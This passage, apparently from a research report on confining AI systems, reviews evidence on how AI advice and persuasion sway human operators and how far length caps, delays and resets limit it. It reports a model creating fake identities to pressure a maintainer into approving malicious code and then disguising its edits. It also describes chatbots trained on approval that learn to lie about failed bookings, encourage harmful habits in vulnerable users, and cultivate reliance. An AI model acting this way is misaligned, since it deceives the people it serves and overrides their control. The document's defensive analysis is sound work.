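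Writers who received suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than the unaided writers did. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text. Reading the list of arguments had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not account for the whole shift.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about topics such as the death penalty or fracking. The opinions of those who received AI suggestions again moved towards the AI's position, while those of unaided writers did not. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. Roughly three quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers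 measured only short-term effects.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied how suggestions affect people as they write. They interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a biased assistant, watching replays of the writing with them, and analysed 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment. When a writer paused to think, a suggestion appeared, and the writer stopped working out their own next point and instead considered whether they agreed with the suggestion, which took less effort.

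One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several suggested criticisms because they "weren't wrong". Writers still felt in control because they could delete anything. The session logs showed that people wrote more about suggested topics, even after accounting for text they had accepted directly. They developed those topics with their own words and examples.

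### Why a small signal can be enough

In all these experiments, people were already going to act, and the signal affected which action they took. The players were going to click one of two squares, and the writers were going to write an essay. The person who reads the signal supplies most of the content of the resulting action, as the insurer does in the strategic confinement argument.

| Experiment | What the signal chose between | Most bits received |
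|---|---|---|
| Two squares (Dezfouli and colleagues) | Reward or none, 100 times | 100 |
| Investment game (Dezfouli and colleagues) | Five repayments, 10 times | 23 |
| Trolley advice (Krügel and colleagues) | For or against pushing | 1 |
| Enemy or civilian (Holbrook and colleagues) | Agree or disagree, 12 times | 12 |
| Autocomplete (Dolan) | Phrases of about 24 words | about 180 per phrase |

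The counts in the table leave out the instructions and any argument attached to the advice. The autocomplete figure uses the estimate of about 370 bits for 50 words of English. Much of that wording may be unnecessary. Bhat and his colleagues sorted the essays into 20 topics, and naming one takes only 4.3 bits.

The trolley experiment shows that bits and influence are only loosely related. With bare advice from ChatGPT, approval differed by 54 percentage points between the two recommendations, so at least 54 people in 100 would have answered differently if the advice had been the opposite. But a participant's answer alone would give an observer only 0.22 bits of information about which advice the participant had read, assuming both were equally common.

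None of these experiments got people to do something outside the choices on offer. That includes the terrorist experiment. Nobody would have picked person C unprompted, but the experimenters had asked everyone to pick someone, and C was one of the choices. A short signal can apparently make people take an option they would otherwise have ignored, provided that somebody has already offered it to them.

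### From volunteers to trained operators

The participants in these experiments were mostly online volunteers with little to lose. A player in the two-square game risked a few cents, and the people on the bridge were hypothetical. An operator who could lose her job or damage a company's systems has more reason to check an answer, but none of these experiments measured how much difference that makes.

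The players also did not know that an adversary was setting the rewards. A warning might have helped, because they could then have tried both squares equally often. But the autocomplete experiment suggests that a warning helps little if people cannot tell which of their thoughts to discount.

The reward-setting adversary had an unusually good opportunity to learn because it practised on a model of hundreds of earlier players, faced the same simple choice 100 times and received every response. Data of this kind also helped in a more realistic setting. *Learning to Lie* (2025) describes AI assistants that helped human teams honestly for ten rounds and then tried to mislead them for fifteen. An attacker trained on data significantly lowered the scores of 13 teams, but the effect of one based on a psychological model, tested on 12 teams, was not statistically significant. Operators rarely face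 the same decision 100 times, which should make this sort of steering harder. That does not protect them from the simpler effect that Holbrook and his colleagues found, because the robot's advice in that study was random and needed no data.

Effects measured in tightly controlled games may also be smaller in other settings. Shani-Narkiss and his coauthors report an effect of 1.16 standard deviations for their winning program. They also cite an analysis that put the average effect of published nudges at 0.04 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) likewise concludes that nudges have smaller average effects than researchers often report, that the effects vary widely, and that nobody can yet predict reliably when a nudge will work.

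Evidence on professional decisions is more limited. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, participants often questioned whether a machine could understand morality, and none described following its advice blindly. This is some reason to expect more resistance from professionals, but the study relies on participants' own accounts, and most of the autocomplete users also denied that the assistant had influenced them.

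The advice experiments apply to an operator only if she is unsure of the answer, cannot check it before acting, and can take the harmful action on her own authority. An engineer choosing between two repairs can try both on a test machine, so bad advice may waste only an afternoon. If she asks whether a new model is safe to connect to the network, there may be no test that settles the question in time. She is then in much the same position as Holbrook's participants, who never found out during the task whether they or the robot had been right.

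## Persuasion in ordinary text, and what shorter and slower messages change

An operator who asks a model whether it is safe to connect to the network will usually want more than a yes or no. She will ask for reasons and follow up on them, and that conversation gives the model a chance to persuade her. In the earliest tests of whether text alone can persuade someone to grant a dangerous permission, a person played the AI.

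### The boxing game

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, bet two people that he could talk them into releasing him from an imaginary box. Both had said they found it hard to imagine what could persuade them. Each game was a private text chat lasting at least two hours, with Yudkowsky as the AI and the other player as the gatekeeper, who alone could release it. Both gatekeepers released the AI, though the first would have won $10 and the second $20 by refusing.

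Yudkowsky then wrote rules for future games. The AI player may lie and use any form of argument, but may not offer the gatekeeper anything in the real world. The release has to be voluntary, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

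These rules handicap the AI player, who is only human and has a few hours. But they also remove most of the protections a laboratory would have. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can say that the week has passed. If the gatekeeper tests the AI's supposed cure for cancer, the AI player decides what the test finds. The gatekeeper also has no committee and may not consult friends.

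In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky described three more games, which he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the other two, bringing his record to three wins in five games. He then stopped playing because he disliked what losing did to him.

Another player, who writes as Tuxedage, reported a win as the AI in 2013 after an earlier loss, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. The second win in the title was as gatekeeper. He then played the two highest bidders and lost to both. He called wins by the AI player "the exception rather than the norm". The gatekeeper in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* had thought it impossible to lose, but gave in to a housemate after about four hours with no money at stake.

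These results are hard to learn much from because nobody outside the games can see how the AI players won. Yudkowsky made the secrecy rule because he thought onlookers who read a winning argument would say it could never have worked on them. He was probably right. The rule also protects the players, and the gatekeeper who lost to a housemate said the conversation would have been different without it. But it prevents anyone from checking whether the gatekeeper faced an argument that would work on a real operator. A gatekeeper might also have given in to draw attention to the dangers of AI. A reader of Tuxedage's winning log confirmed that the players had followed the rules, which excludes bribery but reveals little else.

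The players were also far from a random sample. Yudkowsky's policy was to accept only people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine being persuaded, whereas Tuxedage chose gatekeepers by how much they would pay. Someone who pays hundreds of dollars to face a skilled manipulator may be curious how it feels to lose. Wins by gatekeepers are also less interesting to report, and one reader of the housemates' story mentioned winning as gatekeeper but never writing about it. So we cannot estimate a success rate from the games, and Yudkowsky called his own results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

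If the reports are honest, the games do show that some people who are certain they will refuse can be wrong about themselves. Speed may also matter. Tuxedage advised AI players to prepare a script, set the pace and give the gatekeeper no time to think. The gatekeeper he had beaten said afterwards that, having thought about it, he no longer stood by his decision. One of the games Tuxedage lost ran to about 13,000 words in two and a half hours, or roughly 96,000 bits at the rate estimated earlier for English, so it did not test a narrow channel.

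### Facts persuade more than tailoring

Controlled experiments on persuasion are far larger, but most of them measure opinions. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. According to the preprint, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants were UK adults who rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference, in percentage points (pp), between the average final opinion of people a model had tried to persuade and that of a control group.

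Some participants read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 percentage points (41%) with GPT-4o and by 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. Dividing each difference by its percentage gives an effect of about 7 points for the message alone. A text of about 1,500 bits that the reader could not reply to therefore had roughly two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

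The researchers also told the models which strategy to use. Telling them to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.60 percentage points, compared with 8.34 points when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the reader's moral values did worse than this plain instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's own experiences. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion.

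Tailoring the argument to the individual added much less, an average of 0.43 pp, even when models were given a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also age, gender and party. No method of personalisation gained more than 1 pp. This is mildly reassuring about a model that has information about its operator, although political and demographic details reveal much less about a person than months of working with them would.

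Training for persuasion mattered more. In one method, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the participant's mind most. This raised the persuasiveness of openly available models by 2.32 percentage points. Choosing among 12 drafts takes only 3.6 bits per reply. A length limit would barely reduce this kind of influence, because the second model could still choose among short drafts.

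The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the training and instructions that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. When the models could lie, arguing against the conspiracy was not consistently more persuasive than arguing for it. People who heard the case for the conspiracy also rated the model as more informative than those who heard the case against it.

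### Fifty words every minute and a half

If models persuade by supplying many claims quickly, then limiting the length and speed of their messages should make them less persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested such a limit in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with either an AI system or another person, without knowing which. The first three again measured opinions on British policy, this time against a control group that chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

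Among the human persuaders, ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 pp, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 such workers by 7.2 pp, and elite debaters by 8.3 pp. The debaters had each reached at least the semifinals of a leading international contest. They had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI systems still beat them, by 4.6 pp in an analysis pooling three of the experiments and by 6.0 pp in the first experiment alone.

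For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

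In the same experiment, elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to reply, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in less than a second. The researchers therefore gave a constrained version of the AI a target of 51 words per message and an average delay of 92 seconds.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay in seconds | Shift against control group (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
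| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 8.3 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 9.7 |
| Constrained AI | 55 | 92 | about 9.7 |
| Unconstrained AI | 294 | under 1 | 13.9 |

The constraint cut the AI's words per message by 81% and reduced its persuasive effect from 13.9 to 9.7 percentage points, a loss of 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5). The AI therefore kept about 70% of its effect, or between 60% and 80% allowing for the uncertainty in the loss. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, and its remaining effect was as strong as the best human result in the study.

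For someone worried about fair political debate, limits on bandwidth might count as a success, since no other intervention closed the gap between AI and people. But an operator is choosing between reading the model's arguments and not reading them, and a constrained model still moved people about as far as a coached debating champion did.

The number of claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, this number closely predicted persuasiveness on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally. The two AI results imply a loss of about 2.6 pp each time the number of claims halves. If that pattern continued, six claims would still move opinion by about 7 pp, and the effect would disappear only at around one claim per conversation. This estimate extrapolates from two points, and the researchers tested nothing shorter. Still, it suggests that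 the first cuts in length reduce persuasion least per word removed.

The number of claims cannot fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The coached debaters were as persuasive as the constrained AI with fewer than half as many claims.

Hackenburg and his coauthors offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one claim that matters to a particular reader, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. How much a length limit reduces persuasion depends on which reason is right. If most of the effect comes from the one claim that matters to the reader, a model that could identify that claim in advance would lose very little persuasive power under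 a limit. The small gain from personalisation suggests that the models of 2025 could not do this well.

### What the cap did not test

The experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Either plausibly could, because a short message holds fewer claims and a delay between messages gives the reader time to think of objections to the last one. A laboratory that wanted to adopt only one limit would not know which to choose.

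The limit on length was also an average. Models did not reliably obey an instruction to write a given number of words, so the researchers adjusted the instruction every day to bring the overall average back to the debaters'. If E is the debaters' average, M the model's average so far and p the share of the planned conversations already collected, the next target was

ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

For example, if the goal is 51 words and the average is 60 at the halfway point, the model would next be asked for (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words. Individual messages could therefore run well over 51 words, which a hard limit enforced by software would prevent.

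More importantly, this limit was generous compared with those proposed for confining an AI system. A reply of 51 words every 92 seconds comes to about 16,000 words in an eight-hour day, or well over 100,000 bits. An oracle that picks one of 1,024 prepared answers sends ten bits. The experiment therefore did not directly test channels too small for a sentence, where a model cannot make an argument and can only influence people through its choice of answer.

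People also rated the AI with slower, shorter messages 11.8 pp lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned from it, and about 6 or 7 pp lower on how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them. But they rated it 7.5 pp higher for seeming human. This should matter less for an operator, who already knows she is talking to a machine, than for a stranger online. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a brief answer will make her wary.

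Readers also can't easily protect themselves by ignoring false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. An operator could look up 12 claims in an afternoon but would probably give up on 37, so a limit on length may help more by reducing the number of claims to check than by making the text less persuasive.

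### Donations, quizzes and proposals

People can change their opinions without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment tested whether they would donate money. Professional canvassers from AppcoUK, which had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children, competed with an AI system to persuade people to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. Each conversation took place by text and lasted about ten minutes. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated also gave more.

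This shows that the AI's advantage extends to at least one kind of action. The experiment put no cap on length or speed, so it does not show whether a constrained AI would have raised as much. The action was also cheap and charitable, and the money was a bonus that people had just received. Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier findings that effects on opinions and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, and that conversations dense with information did less to produce political action. So they told the AI to use a different strategy here and explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

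*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders in a quiz with money at stake. The human persuaders earned more if they succeeded. The model was still better at persuading people of both right and wrong answers, and this changed how much the quiz takers earned. However, people complied less over repeated interactions once they had found the AI to be unreliable. Operators can learn from mistakes in the same way if the mistakes come to light soon enough, but a model that lied only about its own access would give them little to learn from.

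An experiment on policy proposals more closely resembles an operator's choice. In Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, a persuader tried to get a target to choose one of three proposals. The persuader knew nine facts about the proposals, and the target knew only five of them. The researchers arranged the facts so that the target would initially prefer one proposal, choose a second if fully informed, and choose the persuader's favourite only after learning two particular facts of the missing four. The persuader could disclose or withhold each of the four, so there were 2⁴ = 16 possible disclosures, and choosing the right one took at most 4 bits.

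OpenAI's model o3 did very well at persuading a program that responded only to relevant facts when it could see what the program knew and valued. When o3 had to ask for this information, it did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well in both cases. But when the targets were people, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, significantly so when it could see what the targets knew and valued. Moore and his coauthors conclude that a model can persuade people through rhetoric without planning around what those people believe.

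This helps explain why a limit on length makes current models less persuasive. They seem to rely on supplying a lot of material rather than on finding out what would convince a particular reader, which would take much less text. o3 is an old model by the end of 2026, so its failure to question the target well is weak evidence about its successors.

### Pressure on a software maintainer

In July 2026 a model tried to get someone who had not volunteered for an experiment to approve a malicious change to a public software project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set AI agents a security challenge with access to the open internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted the change, which would take effect only if one of the project's maintainers approved it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the model looked up the maintainers, created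 several fake identities and used them to press one of the maintainers for approval.

When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The maintainer refused to approve the change.

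Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI attributes the behaviour largely to the model persisting with a difficult task. In some runs, the instructions wrongly made the task look impossible by ordinary means. AISI also could not be certain when the model understood that it was dealing with real people. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. AISI (2026) later confirmed that no real-world harm resulted.

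The maintainer's decision was closer to an operator's than any decision in the persuasion experiments was. Someone responsible for the result had to make a yes-or-no choice about software, and refused despite the pressure. One refusal doesn't show how often others would refuse, and AISI warned that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

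A limit of 51 words would have done little here. The sentence that Constantin quotes has only seven words, and the fake accounts could make a poor argument look like the view of several people. Fake accounts depend on the reader not knowing who is writing. An operator who reads a model's output on a single labelled screen knows that it all comes from one source, so the model cannot pose as a group of her colleagues. Boxing protects her from this however much the model is allowed to write.

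### From political opinions to dangerous permissions

None of these experiments tested whether a trained operator would grant an AI system a dangerous permission. The best measurements come from people with little at stake, and it is unclear how to translate a 9.7 percentage point shift in political opinion into a chance that an operator will connect a model to the network.

A simple example shows why the translation is difficult. Suppose a laboratory's staff rate their willingness to connect a model on a scale from 0 to 100, and each of them would connect it at a rating of 80 or higher. Their ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 20. About 0.6% of them would connect the model without any persuasion. If a conversation with the constrained AI raised every rating by 9.7 points, the figure would be 2.2%, and if one with the unconstrained AI raised every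 rating by 13.9 points, it would be 3.6%.

In this example the constraint cuts the shift in opinion by 30%, but it cuts the additional approvals by nearly half, because so few people are close to the threshold. A constraint may therefore reduce approvals of extreme requests by more than its effect on average opinion suggests. But even a small chance per person matters if many people can grant the permission alone. With 20 such people deciding independently, the chance that at least one says yes would be 12% without persuasion, 36% with the constrained AI and 52% with the unconstrained one. Requiring two particular people to agree would reduce the constrained AI's chance of approval from 2.2% to about 0.05% if they judged independently, which they might not do after reading the same persuasive answer.

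Everything in the example except the two shifts is invented, and the shifts may not carry over to an operator. They would probably be smaller, because an operator knows that the system may be trying to influence her, has rules to follow and could lose her job. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 percentage points, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less), though both groups were members of the public.

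Other differences could make an operator easier to persuade than the participants were. Most people have heard arguments about immigration or taxes before, whereas an operator may have no settled view on a technical question and may depend on the model for the facts. She may also talk to the same system every day and come to rely on it more, while the participants had only a few conversations with strangers. And she has fewer independent sources. A voter who doubts a claim about tax can search for it, but nobody has published anything about a model that finished training last week.

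On balance, the opinion studies are good evidence that brief text from a model can change an operator's beliefs, but weak evidence about what she will then allow. They are more useful for comparing defences than for predicting approvals. If shorter and slower messages keep 70% of their effect on voters, they would probably still have some effect on engineers.

If an approval does not take effect immediately, time may be a better protection than short messages. In September 2026 Hackenburg and his coauthors followed up with 2,782 participants from the first three experiments. Five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The earlier study had found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. In the donation experiment, a new offer of £1 about four and a half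 months later showed no lasting effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

A laboratory cannot wait months before every decision, and neither study measured what happens after a day or a week. A delay also helps only if the operator reconsiders during it, preferably with someone who has not read the model's case. She might instead consult a second model that watches the conversation for manipulation. *LLM Wardens* (2026) examines this approach. But if she can connect the server as soon as she is convinced, changing her mind a month later would be too late to prevent it.

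## Influence that grows over a long working relationship

An operator who consults the same model every working day may stop checking its routine answers after a few months of good ones, and eventually stop checking the important ones too. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) describes this process mathematically. Its example is a driver who at first checks an assistant's directions, stops because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone. The driver still wants to go to the same places, and no single instruction did any harm.

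### How reliance grows in Oberman's model

In each round, an AI advisor sends a message and a person acts. With probability ε, which Oberman calls the influence coefficient, she does what the message recommends. Otherwise she does what she would have done anyway.

His central assumption is that the advisor's own messages change ε, according to the rule

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ)

δ is the share of her reliance that fades each round, and η is how strongly the latest message increases it. A flattering or engaging message has a high η, and a plain answer has an η of zero. The factor 1 − εₜ is the share of her behaviour that does not yet follow the advice, so growth slows as reliance rises. If nothing fades and η is 0.01, one message raises her reliance from 20% to 20.8%, but only from 80% to 80.2%.

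If reliance does fade, constant cultivation (Oberman's word for building reliance) brings it to a steady level of η/(η + δ). When η and δ are both 0.01, the person eventually follows the advice half the time.

A message can build reliance even when it recommends what the person already planned to do. Suppose an engineer proposes a sensible repair, and the advisor praises her judgment and tells her to go ahead. A reviewer looking for bad advice would find none, but the engineer may be a little more inclined to accept the advisor's next recommendation.

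### When building reliance pays

Oberman models an advisor whose goal is approval. In each round it earns q + αε, where q is approval for the message's content and αε is a bonus that grows with reliance. The bonus represents the idea that someone who already defers to an advisor questions its answers less and rates them higher. Oberman assumes this bonus rather than deriving it.

Each round, the advisor can either give the most helpful answer, which leaves η at zero, or cultivate, which makes the message slightly less useful and so lowers immediate approval by c. Cultivating gives up approval now to gain more later. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the discount factor γ, the weight the advisor gives to approval one round later. At γ = 0.95, a point of approval in the next round is worth 0.95 points now, and one in the round after that is worth about 0.90.

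When reliance is at zero, one cultivating message raises it by η. This earns αη in the next round, then a little less in each later round because of fading and discounting. The total is αηγ/(1 − γ(1 − δ)), which exceeds the cost c only if γ is above

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

Below this patience threshold, the advisor always answers plainly. Above it, if there is no fading, the advisor's best policy is to cultivate in every round until reliance reaches a stopping level, and to answer plainly from then on. The stopping level is 1 − c(1 − γ)/(αηγ), which approaches 100% as the advisor becomes more patient.

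### Fifteen rounds and sixteen

In Oberman's worked example, α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01 and reliance does not fade. The patience threshold is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909, so an advisor with a discount factor of 0.95 is patient enough to cultivate reliance if the relationship lasts. But if a reset returns reliance to zero at the end of each session, the advisor has to recoup any investment before the session ends.

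In a session of 15 rounds, a cultivating message in the first round raises approval by 0.01 in each of the 14 rounds that follow. After discounting, these gains add up to 0.097, less than the 0.1 lost by sending the message, so the best policy never cultivates. With a sixteenth round, the gains add up to 0.102, and cultivating in the first round becomes worthwhile.

The change at 16 rounds is sharp but small. Only the first message of the session is worth using for cultivation, and it raises reliance to 1%. The same arithmetic gives the best policy for longer sessions:

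| Rounds before a reset | Rounds spent cultivating | Reliance reached |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 12 | 11% |
| 100 | 54 | 42% |
| No reset | 64 | 47% |

These figures depend on the assumption that reliance never fades. If 5% of it faded each round, the threshold would rise to 0.952, and the same advisor would never cultivate, however long the relationship lasted. The example shows that the length of a relationship can change what an approval-seeking advisor does, but 15 rounds is not a recommended limit for real systems.

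A low-bandwidth channel would not prevent any of this. The advisor in the example has only three messages (a plain answer, a cultivating one and one that repeats the person's own choice), which carry at most 1.58 bits per round. Real flattery takes more words, but an oracle restricted to yes and no could still earn an operator's trust by answering correctly for a year.

### What a check, a cap and a reset achieve

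Oberman measures control by what a person can guarantee for herself, whatever the advisor says. In the example, she chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth nothing. Alone, she always does the hard task and gets 1 per round. If the advisor recommends the easy task, she does the hard one only when she ignores the advice, so she can guarantee 1 − ε per round, where ε is the chance that she follows it. At the 47% in the last row of the table, her guarantee has fallen from 1 to 0.53.

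This loss can occur even when the advisor isn't hostile. An advisor that always recommended what she would have chosen herself would do her no harm in practice, but she would still be vulnerable if it changed. Oberman counts this vulnerability as lost control and credits the advisor's good behaviour separately.

Oberman first considers a check made once, at deployment. The laboratory confirms that people mostly ignore the advisor, and requires that no message change a person's behaviour by more than her current reliance allows. Every message passes, because advice that a person follows with probability ε can change her behaviour by at most ε. But ε can rise over time. Oberman proves that any bound on the eventual loss that depends on reliance at deployment but not on the advisor's patience can be no lower than the maximum loss. This result follows partly from how he defines the check, since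 nobody should expect one measurement to limit something that can grow afterwards. A laboratory could measure reliance repeatedly and respond to the results, but the paper does not cover such adaptive checks.

A lasting cap on ε bounds the loss of control. If ε can never exceed a limit L, the person loses at most L/(1 − γ)² in total discounted value, out of a possible 1/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.95 the possible total is 20, so a 1% cap guarantees that she loses no more than 4, but a 5% cap allows her to lose all 20. These are worst cases over all situations, and in the example of the two tasks she would lose only 5% under a 5% cap. Still, relying on the general guarantee requires a cap so low that she would hardly use the advisor. A cap also leaves the advisor with a reason to cultivate until ε reaches the limit.

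Frequent enough resets, as in the 15-round session, remove the advisor's reason to cultivate reliance, but they do not limit what happens within a session. An advisor that cultivated reliance anyway, perhaps because it had a goal other than approval, could reach 13% reliance by the fifteenth round.

The reset in Oberman's model, which he describes as a memory wipe, also returns the person's reliance to a fixed starting level. Wiping a chatbot's memory would remove what it had learned about an engineer, but she would still remember a year of good answers. Resetting her reliance would also require changing her habits, for example by giving her a different advisor or a period of working alone. Otherwise she would start the next session relying on the chatbot about as much as she did at the end of the last one.

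Neither a cap nor a reset undoes past steering. Oberman illustrates this with a person who starts in a good situation and can move to a bad one that she can never leave. An advisor recommends that move every round, and a cap holds her reliance at 1%. The chance that she has made the move is 63% after 100 rounds and 95% after 300. Similarly, an operator cannot recall a file that someone outside has copied, though she can disconnect a server that she should not have connected. Irreversible decisions therefore need their own protection, however little she normally relies on the model.

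### What the model leaves out

Oberman calls his update rule a caricature and states several limits. In the model, the person's goals never change, although a long relationship could alter what she wants as well as how often she defers. Her unaided skill never declines either. If an engineer forgot how to diagnose faults because the advisor always did it, a reset would restore her independence but not that skill. The model also uses one number for all of her reliance, although she may trust an AI system to fix code but distrust it about its own permissions.

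The person can only follow the advice or ignore it, so she cannot learn something from the message and form a third plan. This excludes most of what happens in a persuasive conversation and much of what makes advice useful.

Oberman's model assumes that reliance on the advice never depends on its quality, which may be the most important simplification for operators. He chose this deliberately so that his guarantees would hold however good or bad the advice was. An engineer whose repairs keep failing would presumably become more careful, which would make cultivation harder than the model implies.

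### Chatbots trained on users' approval

The assumption that an approval-seeking system will learn to influence people has some experimental support. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its replies. The researchers retrained Llama on the best and worst conversations, then repeated the process with the new version.

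Harmful behaviour appeared within a few repetitions. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The simulated users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users asked for support with harmful habits, such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage those habits.

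Williams and his coauthors then made only 2% of the users in this second setting respond well to harmful encouragement. These users had background descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The trained chatbot gave these users harmful encouragement and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. It also scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

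Mixing safety examples into the training data, even as 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The researchers also had a second language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead. In one reply, it asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

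These results support Oberman's claim that rewarding approval can produce manipulation without anyone intending it, but they do not test his claim about patience. The conversations were with simulated users and lasted one or two exchanges. The chatbot gained by exploiting dependence that the researchers had written into those users, not by creating it. In trials with up to ten steps, training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

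Even with a long memory, a system will act for the sake of later conversations only if it has learned to value approval in them. Training with an episodic reward, which counts only the current question, would not teach it to do so. Nobody has yet shown that a language model will give up approval now to build reliance that benefits it many conversations later, which is the behavior central to Oberman's argument.

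### Deference in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of deference in ordinary use, covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. The team used language models to classify the conversations, so no researcher had to read them. They looked for signs that a user might adopt false beliefs, hand over moral judgments or let the chatbot make personal decisions.

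Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information, made up 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

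The low figure for software gives operators little reason to assume that technical staff keep checking an AI system's work. The researchers studied decisions that involve personal values, and their scale classed help with purely technical tasks as harmless. An engineer who accepted every line of code without reading it would therefore barely affect the figure.

A second set of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations indirectly supports Oberman's approval bonus. Conversations with moderate or severe signs of deference or distorted belief received a higher share of positive ratings than average. But when users had acted on the chatbot's advice and regretted it, the share was well below average. Approval may therefore rise with reliance only until the person notices a bad result.

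Developers usually train a preference model to predict which replies people will prefer, then reward the chatbot based on those predictions rather than directly on such ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one such model on 360 prompts designed to invite too much deference. Choosing the reply it rated highest from as many as 32 neither raised nor lowered the rate of harmful replies by much. For this preference model, Oberman's bonus seems close to zero.

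The share of rated conversations with these warning signs also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Growing reliance could explain the rise, but so could a change in who left ratings or a greater willingness among users to discuss personal problems. The researchers did not follow individuals across conversations. They could see that heavily reliant users were more likely to defer, but not whether earlier conversations had made those users more reliant.

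### Trust that starts high

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, followed the same people, but only through five short chats in one session. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor. Participants did not know that the researchers had told the advisor which answer to defend.

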